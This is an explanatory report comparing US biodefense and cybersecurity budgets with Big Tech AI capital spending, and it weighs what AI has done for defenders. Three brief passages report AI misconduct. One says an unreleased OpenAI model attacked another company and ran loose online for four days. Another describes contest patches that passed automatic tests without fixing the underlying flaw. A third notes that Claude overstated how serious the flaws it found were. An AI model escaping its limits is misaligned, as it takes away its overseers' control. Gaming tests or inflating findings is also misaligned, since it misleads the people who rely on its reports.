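The administration argues that CISA strayed from its job. The Office of Management and Budget describes the request as restoring the agency to its "original mission of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure". Officials accuse CISA of helping to censor Americans through its work on election misinformation. They also argue that some programs duplicate each other, states should handle matters such as school safety, and better technology and cheaper contracts can achieve the same results for less money.

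Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that in 2023 CISA was spending just $2 million on countering information operations, an effort that Republicans in Congress had asked for during Trump's first term. Thompson is right that misinformation work cannot justify cuts of $386 million, since $2 million is about half of one percent of that amount. The election security team that the request would abolish has 14 people.

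The administration has a stronger argument for cutting positions. According to a program-by-program review of the request by Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, 301 of the 867 positions are already vacant, 223 belong to a chemical-plant inspection program whose legal authority has lapsed, and 63 deal with bombing prevention and school safety. Removing these positions, two-thirds of the total, would do little direct harm to cyber defense. But many of the vacancies exist because the administration pushed people out, so calling them surplus is somewhat circular.

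The other cuts are harder to reconcile with a return to the core mission. CISA would lose $19.3 million for penetration tests of infrastructure operators and expects to do up to 240 fewer of them, a reduction of about 60 percent. The cut equals roughly $80,000 per canceled test. Its regional offices would lose $42 million and 71 field advisers. CyberSentry would lose three-quarters of its budget, a cut CISA attributes to improved technology. CISA would also stop paying for $45 million of training and send people to other free courses.

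The request would give CISA $66 million more to buy monitoring tools for federal networks and add 53 coordinators to work with states and territories. On balance, it would move CISA toward protecting the government's own computers and away from protecting everyone else's. One argument for this is that the government is responsible for its own networks. But a small town's water utility often has no money for security, whereas federal agencies have sources other than CISA.

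In late August 2026, before Congress had acted, CISA ended six kinds of free assessment that its regional staff had offered to infrastructure operators. CISA described them as redundant, while McKay reports that the agency was short of staff and resources. James A. Lewis, a veteran of US cyber policy, told McKay that CISA had already stopped functioning. That is an exaggeration, since the agency still has more than 2,000 staff and issues warnings every week, but the worry is fair when applied to its field services.

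### What Congress did in 2026

When Congress softened the cut the administration wanted for fiscal 2026, it set aside $20 million for critical hires, according to Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee. Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) reports that lawmakers also told CISA, in their statement on the bill, to keep a workforce consistent with the number of staff they were funding.

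In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a homeland security bill for fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Next DHS Spending Bill Gets House Republicans' Panel Approval* (2026). CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reports that the bill would give CISA $2.4 billion. If the Democrats' figure of a $250 million cut is right, the amount is about $2.355 billion, which is less than the president requested. Republicans would also move $100 million left over from earlier years to CISA's main programs, which would close most of the gap with the request. The bill includes $31 million to hire people for critical jobs.

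The Senate Appropriations Committee released its version on November 12, and the two chambers still have to agree. Until December 11, the stopgap law keeps CISA's funding at roughly its 2026 level. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the stopgap also extends the law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks with the government. That protection, which costs the government almost nothing, also expires on December 11.

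Advances in AI hacking have changed what some members of Congress say about CISA, but they have not yet changed its budget. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model attacked another company and was loose on the internet for four days. According to a Politico report relayed in *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (Davis, 2026), a growing number of Republicans then wanted to restore CISA's funding and rehire staff. One of them, Morgan Luttrell of Texas, had earlier voted to stop the agency from paying its director.

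Congress had set CISA's 2026 budget before that incident, and the stopgap continues it. The first real chance to respond is the 2027 bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and plan close oversight of the cuts, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). They take over in January, so if the current Congress finishes the 2027 bill in December, their first full budget for CISA will be for fiscal 2028.

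### What companies spend to protect themselves

Private spending on security is far larger than public spending. Gartner, a market research company, forecast in July 2025 that the world would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026, up from $213 billion in 2025. The forecast covers security software, network security products and services from outside firms.

The global market figure is hard to compare with a government budget. It includes what governments buy, so adding it to the federal total would count some purchases twice. It also leaves out the salaries of a company's own security staff, which can be one of its biggest security costs. If governments accounted for a fifth of the market, other buyers would still spend about $190 billion, or nine times the $21 billion that the US government spends on cyber defense. The one-fifth share is an assumption, but other buyers would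 still spend far more than the US government even if the share were much larger.

Big banks can spend heavily on their own protection. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it. CISA had fewer employees than that across all its work in March 2026. Private owners pay for security when they have money to lose and can afford protection, but some important systems have neither a rich owner nor a government department responsible for securing them.

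### Who is left uncovered

Small water utilities are the clearest case. Lewis told McKay about meeting a large state's association of water utilities, many of which had about a dozen employees and one person who did cybersecurity in their spare time. Attackers don't need much skill to break into such utilities. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. This was one of a group of attacks on devices that were open to the internet and often still had the manufacturer's default password. Workers switched to manual control, and the water stayed safe.

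A 2018 law requires water systems to assess their cyber risks but exempts those that serve 3,300 people or fewer, which are the majority. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction seven months later, after several states and water industry groups sued. A utility with a few thousand customers would have to raise their bills to hire even one security specialist, so it benefits more than a large company does from the kind of free federal help that CISA has been reducing.

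Rural hospitals have more computers to protect and often already lose money. Ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, can force a hospital to divert ambulances, and in the countryside the next emergency room may be an hour's drive away. Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. St. Margaret's Health in Spring Valley, Illinois, closed in 2023 and said one reason was a ransomware attack that had kept it from billing insurers for months.

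The Biden administration proposed $800 million for fiscal 2025 to help hospitals with few resources adopt basic protections, but Congress did not provide the money. A 2021 law provided $1 billion over four years in grants for state and local governments, and CyberScoop's *Congressional appropriators move to extend information-sharing law, fund CISA* reports that appropriators moved to extend the program. Some public hospitals and utilities can benefit if their state chooses to spend the money on them.

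Volunteer-run software is a different problem because companies and governments everywhere build their systems on it. Some of the most widely used free, open-source components have only one or two unpaid maintainers. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, which encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

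Ten years later, somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the overworked volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system, and then added a backdoor to it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by chance while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long.

No utility board or hospital owner is responsible for a component like this, and each company that uses it can hope that another will pay for its upkeep. AI tools that find flaws could help maintainers, and in 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to one. But such tools could also overwhelm volunteers with reports of flaws that still need fixing. Germany has tried direct public funding through its Sovereign Tech Agency, which has invested more than €20 million in open-source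 projects since 2022. That is a small sum compared with what a single large bank spends on its own security.

### The UK and the European Union

Britain's most recent overall figure comes from its 2022 cyber strategy, which promised £2.6 billion over three years, or nearly £870 million a year, for cybersecurity and for replacing outdated government computers. In January 2026 the government added a plan worth more than £210 million to improve the security of public services. The two sums cover different things, so the smaller one does not indicate a cut. Neither includes a figure for the budget of the National Cyber Security Centre, the nearest British equivalent to CISA. The centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and is funded through the intelligence budget. Britain has also had trouble filling government cybersecurity jobs, one in three of which was vacant or held by a temporary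 worker, according to a January 2025 report by the National Audit Office.

The European Union's own spending is smaller because national governments handle most cyber defense. Its Digital Europe program has €390 million for cybersecurity from 2025 to 2027, an average of €130 million a year for 27 countries. The EU offered €30 million to improve the security of hospitals and other health providers. It is also paying €36 million over three years for a reserve of private security firms that member states can call on during a major attack. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a budget of less than €30 million a year, compared with more than €200 million for Germany's national agency.

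## What companies and governments spend on AI

An AI investment figure in a headline may refer to new data centers, an AI developer's computing bill, the money a startup has raised or a government program. These figures overlap because developers use investors' money to pay their computing bills, and those payments help cover the cost of the data centers. The best single measure of private spending is capital expenditure (capex) on long-lived assets such as data centers, because it is the largest annual figure and big companies report it every quarter.

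### Data centers and chips

The table shows capex, in billions of dollars, for the four biggest spenders. The amounts come from Fitzgerald, except for Microsoft's quarterly spending, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
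| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | 630 or more | 720–740 | 210.2 |

The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of the year. To match their guidance, they would have to spend another $205–225 billion in the last three, about as much as in the third quarter. That looks achievable, since Microsoft alone expects to spend more than $50 billion.

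In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the previous twelve months and that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion. Amazon therefore spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment in that time, close to the $220 billion it plans to spend in the calendar year. Fitzgerald's quarterly figure is slightly broader than Amazon's cash spending because it includes finance leases, which work much like buying equipment in installments.

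Some reports give a total of $828 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reaches this figure by adding up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI but also builds rockets and satellites. The figure is an upper limit for the five companies because it uses the top of each company's range. Neither total covers Oracle, specialist data center firms or Chinese companies.

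The four companies spent roughly $150 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. The midpoint of their guidance for 2026 is almost five times what they spent in 2023.

### How much of the capex is for AI

None of the four companies publishes a figure for AI alone. Amazon's AI spending is the hardest to isolate because the company also runs a huge retail business. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. The cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, or 65 percent. (Fitzgerald gives the share as more than 73 percent, but the amounts in the same post imply 65.) The cloud division's data centers run ordinary websites and databases as well as AI. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority"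 of its third-quarter capital spending went on technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI.

If AI accounts for 50–65 percent of Amazon's capital expenditure and 70–95 percent of the other three companies', the four will spend between $470 billion and $630 billion on AI in 2026. These percentages are guesses, but they are reasonable given the companies' statements.

Another way to estimate AI spending is to start from what the companies spent before the boom. If their non-AI spending had stayed at $150 billion, the 2023 total, about $580 billion of the 2026 capex would be for AI. If it had doubled, about $430 billion would be. Amazon's results give this method some support. Its annual purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, and the company says the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence".

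The two methods together suggest that AI accounts for between 60 and 85 percent of the four companies' capex, or $430–630 billion. Better accounts would narrow that range but would not remove the uncertainty, because the boundary between AI and other spending is blurred. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary computing and storage. Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, a use of AI that does little to help anyone write software or design a virus.

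Capital spending also pays for several years of use. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years and its data centers between seven and forty. At that rate, a company that spends $60 billion on servers this year is buying about $10 billion of computing a year for six years.

### What one developer spends

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The accounts show what an AI developer spends when it rents most of its computers.

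Anthropic's revenue from July to September was just under $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion spent on computing at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations.

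EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That was a little over half of its total operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Some of that computing serves paying customers, so not all of the $8.9 billion went to research. Anthropic's own capital expenditure over the same six months was only $482 million, which Tully (2026) found surprisingly low in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

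Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

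Money raised is a poor guide to spending too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it. Investors then paid about $81 billion for shares when the company went public on November 19, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). Most of that money will pay for computing in later years. The same caution applies to industry totals, such as the roughly $200 billion of venture funding for AI companies that Crunchbase, which tracks startups, counted in 2025.

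### How the same dollar gets counted twice

Suppose a pension fund invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends $2 billion on salaries and pays a cloud company $8 billion for computing. The cloud company spends $6 billion of that on chips and $2 billion on electricity and staff. Journalists could then report four different figures, all from the same $10 billion.

| Figure | Amount |
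|---|---|
| The developer's funding | $10 billion |
| The developer's costs | $10 billion |
| The cloud company's capex | $6 billion |
| The chip maker's sales | $6 billion |
| All four added together | $32 billion |

Only $10 billion was originally put in, and it paid for $6 billion of chips, $2 billion of the developer's salaries, and $2 billion of electricity and cloud staff. The other $22 billion is the same money counted again as it was passed on.

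A cloud company usually buys chips up front, with its own cash or borrowed money, and earns the cost back through several years of rent. Adding its capital spending to a developer's computing bill therefore counts the same chips twice, first as a purchase and then as rent.

The overlap is harder to see when the cloud company is also the investor. If the $10 billion in the example had come from the cloud company, $8 billion of it would have returned as sales. Amazon, for instance, invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and has offered Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic has committed at least $110.0 billion to Amazon, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It has also committed at least $121.3 billion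 to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, both of which have invested in it.

These deals still produce real data centers, and the only problem is in adding up the deals. Gains on the investments can add to the confusion. Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter, mostly because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. That income is neither money spent on AI nor cash from customers.

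A total is safest when it counts spending at only one point in the chain. Capex measures what companies are building. Developers' costs better measure the effort that goes into particular models, and they include salaries, which capex leaves out.

### Why $895 billion is not a yearly figure

In a filing on November 2, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in future commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

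The total for Anthropic's commitments, like the $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate Project, covers many years. It is nearly thirteen times the $70.7 billion committed for the coming year, so a fair comparison with one year of a public budget would use the smaller figure.

Some of the money may never be paid. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the portion that is conditional or can be terminated at $213.8 billion. The commitments to the three cloud companies are firmer because Anthropic owes that money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the companies deliver it.

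Anthropic signs such long contracts because data centers take years to build. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity long before it knows how much revenue it will bring. Anthropic risks losing customers to competitors if it orders too little and being unable to pay if it orders too much. Cloud companies face the same problem when they order the equipment they rent out. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, some of them for equipment that customers such as Anthropic will rent. Adding the two companies' commitments would therefore count some of the same computing twice.

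### What governments spend

Public spending on AI is much smaller and harder to trace. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a Washington think tank, put US federal spending on AI research and development at roughly $3 billion a year. *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts total federal R&D funding for fiscal 2024 at $202 billion, so AI's share was about 1.5 percent. The AI figure is now two years old, and SCSP warns that agencies do not report such spending in a standard or timely way.

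A larger number, $32 billion, often appears beside it. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that amount in 2021 as a target for yearly research outside defense, but Congress never appropriated it. Authorized amounts can also overstate actual spending, because an authorization permits a program but usually leaves the funding to a later law. SCSP found that several research agencies had received less than the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized for them.

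Estimates of military spending on AI depend heavily on what counts as AI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, whose cost includes motors and airframes as well as software. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

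China's government may spend more on AI than any other government, but much of its support goes through investment funds, local governments and state-owned companies. A national AI fund started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. That March, officials announced a fund for AI and other advanced technologies that they hope will attract 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over twenty years, partly from private investors. Bank of America estimated that the Chinese government would supply up to $56 billion of the country's AI capex in 2025. If that is roughly right, China's public spending on AI is many times what the two funds alone suggest, though still well below the American companies' capex.

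In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the other €50 billion was to be public money, some of it from existing programs. The Commission's regular research and digital programs put about €1 billion a year into AI. That is much closer to a yearly EU budget for AI than €200 billion is, but it understates public spending across Europe because national governments also fund AI.

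In Britain, announcements have been an unreliable guide to government spending on AI. The Conservative government promised £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for other AI computing. Labour shelved both after taking office in 2024, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside. In June 2025 Labour promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer after all. Adding up these announcements would give a total of more than £2 billion, but would count the Edinburgh supercomputer twice.

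### The autumn fall in share prices and the plans for 2027

Investors grew nervous about this spending in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on October 29, their worst day ever, after the company reported disappointing earnings and record capital spending. The next day, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, although a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel also contributed. Microsoft's shares, however, rose after it reported its results.

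The main worry is falling free cash flow. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Of the five companies in the $828 billion total, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that used to pay for data centers out of profits increasingly have to borrow, which gives lenders and shareholders more power to slow their spending.

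So far the plans have barely changed. The four companies' guidance for 2026 was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

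Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Evercore and Bank of America also forecast $1 trillion of AI capital spending that year, but they did so in April, well before stocks fell. The companies' own statements are more recent but also predate November 5, when the Nasdaq Composite dropped another 5.5 percent, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The first real test of the 2027 plans should come in late January, when the companies usually publish results.

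## Calculating the ratio and what it shows

The narrowest version of the ratio compares the budgets of two agencies with the capital spending of four companies. ASPR has $3,693 million for fiscal 2026 and CISA has $2,605 million, for a total of $6.3 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to Fitzgerald. The agencies' combined budget is 0.86 percent of the midpoint of that range, $730 billion.

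A broad version of the ratio counts defensive work across the federal government by adding the biodefense crosscut ($12.1 billion), civilian agencies' cybersecurity ($12.5 billion) and the Pentagon's cybersecurity portfolio ($8.3–9.1 billion). Those totals already include ASPR and CISA. The sum is about $33 billion, or 4.6 percent of capex.

| What counts as defense | Billions of dollars | Share of $730 billion | Mismatches |
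|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR and CISA | 6.3 | 0.9% | US fiscal year against calendar year; US budgets against companies' worldwide spending |
| Federal biodefense, civilian cybersecurity and Pentagon cybersecurity | 32.9–33.7 | 4.5–4.6% | As above; biodefense is for fiscal 2022, civilian cybersecurity is an estimate for 2026, and the Pentagon figure is a request for 2026 |
| The same, plus the Pentagon's cyber operations and research | 39.7 | 5.4% | As above; some of the money pays for attacks |
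| Federal biodefense and cybersecurity, plus private security spending | About 225 | About 31% | The private figure is a worldwide forecast from July 2025, less a guess at what governments buy |

The biodefense figure is the weakest. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) lists the spending Congress enacted for fiscal 2022, when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 had pushed up health spending. The total leaves out classified programs and emergency COVID-19 money. It includes almost $1.2 billion for the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. Still, if the true figure for 2026 were a third higher or lower, the broad ratio would move by only about half a percentage point.

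The four companies build data centers around the world, so the ratio could arguably include other governments' spending too. Britain and the EU budget roughly $4 billion a year for biodefense and cyber defense, which would add another half a percentage point.

Including private spending changes the ratio far more. Adding the estimated $190 billion that non-government buyers spend on security worldwide raises it from under 5 percent to about 31 percent.

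The ratio also depends on what goes underneath. In the next table, the broad count is the $33 billion for federal biodefense and cybersecurity.

| Compared with | Billions of dollars | ASPR and CISA | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four companies' capex, 2026 | 730 | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| The part of that capex that is probably for AI | 430–630 | 1.0–1.5% | 5–8% |
| The four companies' capex, 2027, if forecasts are right and budgets stay flat | 1,000 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
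| Federal research and development on AI, 2024 | 3 | 2 times as much | 11 times as much |

The comparison with federal research reverses the result. The federal government spends about twice as much on ASPR and CISA as the Special Competitive Studies Project estimates it was spending on AI research and development in 2024. The tiny ratio at the top of the table mostly reflects that companies, rather than the government, build AI in the United States, so it is poor evidence that officials chose capability over defense.

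Some people prefer to express the comparison in time. In the third quarter, the four companies spent about $2.3 billion a day, enough to match ASPR's annual budget in 39 hours and CISA's in 27. This is the narrow ratio in other units, but the gap looks slightly larger because third-quarter spending was above the year's average.

### From a small ratio to an underfunded defense

The usual reason for quoting the ratio is to argue that governments spend too little on defense. That conclusion needs some further premises:

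1. Investment in AI makes attacks more dangerous, roughly in line with the dollars spent.
2. The same investment does much less for defenders.
3. The budgets in the ratio pay for most of the defense.
4. More money would buy more protection.

The premise about budgets is mostly true of biodefense, where the government is often almost the only buyer. Biodefense spending alone equals 0.5 percent of capex if only ASPR is counted, and 1.7 percent if the crosscut is used. In cyber defense, private buyers spend about nine times as much as the federal government, so the premise is mostly false there and a ratio that omits them badly understates total spending. Very little of that private money reaches small water utilities, however.

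The other premises need more work.

### Whose spending defenders have to match

One objection to the ratio is that defense spending should be compared with what attackers spend, not with investment in AI. A hospital has to keep out ransomware gangs, which do not build data centers, so it seems odd to measure its defenses against Amazon's construction budget.

Comparing biodefense spending with attackers' budgets would make it look extravagant. The FBI concluded that one scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and contaminated buildings that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean. Preparing the letters cost a minute fraction of one year's spending on Project BioShield. Moulange points out in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that a vial of something dangerous is far cheaper than billions of vaccine doses.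 Partly for this reason, a defender can outspend an attacker thousands of times over and still lose, so attackers' budgets are no better as a yardstick.

They also don't capture people's worry that attackers can use AI capabilities somebody else paid for. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model that is good at breaking into networks. Some months later, another developer releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, and a gang rents a server for $5,000 to run it. The gang has spent the same amount as last year, but a hospital it targets now faces a much more capable attacker.

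There is decent evidence that this kind of spillover happens. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper, more efficient models rather than the few most capable ones. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that neither export controls nor companies' safeguards can contain a technology that is so cheap to copy and adapt. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and benefits if the threat sounds serious, but its account is consistent with what AI companies have disclosed about their own models.

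The damage so far is smaller than AI's capability might suggest. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports research by the security company VulnCheck. A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1 percent figure probably understates attackers' use of AI, since an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason not to reveal the method. But it does suggest that most flaws found with AI have not led to attacks.

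AI investment makes attacks more dangerous, but not in proportion to the amount spent, because capital expenditure pays for serving customers as well as for building better models. Nobody has worked out how much harm each dollar of data center spending adds.

### What AI has done for defenders

The best-documented test of AI for cyber defense is the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. DARPA (2024) set the total prize money at $29.5 million. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

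Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in *SoK*. The systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, including some that hospitals and infrastructure depend on. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in them. Most were new, though modeled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

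A system could earn up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed by making the program fail, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. It could earn up to one point for judging correctly whether another tool's warning was real, and up to seven for linking all the evidence about a flaw into one report. Systems lost points for wrong links, lateness and inaccuracy. The organizers set these weights according to how much of a developer's time each result would save or waste.

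The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year before, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later put the numbers at 25 and 12.

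AI accounts for only part of the systems' success. Zhang and colleagues separately ran ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program varied inputs until something breaks, and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any AI. Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Much of the ranking depended on reliability. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems of the second- and third-placed teams.

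DARPA's most quoted number is the average cost of $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a warning or a linked report. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, so $152 per task implies about 2,360 successful tasks. That is far more than the number of distinct flaws and presumably includes many repeats, since one malfunctioning system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 each. This overstates what one good system would cost, because several teams often patched the same flaw, but it also leaves out salaries and prizes. Even so, $8,300 is cheap by the standards of security work.

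Automatic tests missed some faulty patches. When experts checked the patches by hand, 16 to 21 percent of those from the more accurate systems failed. A typical bad patch for an endless loop stopped the loop after a fixed number of iterations without fixing the cause. Such errors may be tolerable in a contest, but a company running a power grid would want a person to review the patches before using them.

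After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw.

### More flaws than people can fix

Anthropic has since found many more flaws with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

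The results for open-source software show how little of this turns into protection without human work. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. It had reported 1,596 to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures from Anthropic's dashboard relayed by Openwall (2026), a security mailing list. Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human effort needed to check, report and repair flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

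In May, many patches were still on their way. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked again in September and found 26,153 possible flaws, about 2,500 of them reported and 202 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. By either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in five of the flaws reported to them. Claude also exaggerated how serious the flaws were, rating 91.5 percent as serious where maintainers rated 51.3 percent of the same flaws that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic's own records. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check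 its claims.

By the autumn the problem had spread well beyond Glasswing. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found, nearly half as many people as CISA employed in March. In mid-November Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration all had outages, and there were signs that rushed patches had caused them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks the number of new patches may have peaked.

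These results weaken the premise that AI investment does little for defenders. AI probably finds flaws for owners at least as well as for thieves, and owners can look first. If just 1 percent of the four companies' AI capital spending served defenders, that would be worth $4–6 billion a year, close to the combined budgets of ASPR and CISA. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody publishes the real share.

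But a patch doesn't protect a utility until someone installs it, and AI companies' investment doesn't pay for the engineer to do that or for a new controller when the old one is too old to patch. The large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities therefore raises demand for the kind of field help that CISA has been cutting.

Biodefense depends even more on the work that follows a discovery. AI can suggest a vaccine design in an afternoon, but the vaccine must still go through trials, manufacturing and stockpiling. Moulange describes protein design as neutral between attack and defense, because the same tools can help design a treatment or make a disease worse. Attackers also have the advantage that a pathogen spreads by itself, unlike a vaccine. Moulange thinks tools for tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it are more promising, because they deter attackers without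 helping them.

### Where money is not the main obstacle

Another reply to the ratio is that good defense often costs very little. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think organizations can largely manage the threat from AI with controls they already know about. Anthropic's advice to network owners, which it admits is not new, includes requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping thorough logs. These measures work even when a patch is late. Many organizations haven't adopted them, for reasons other than a lack of billions in funding.

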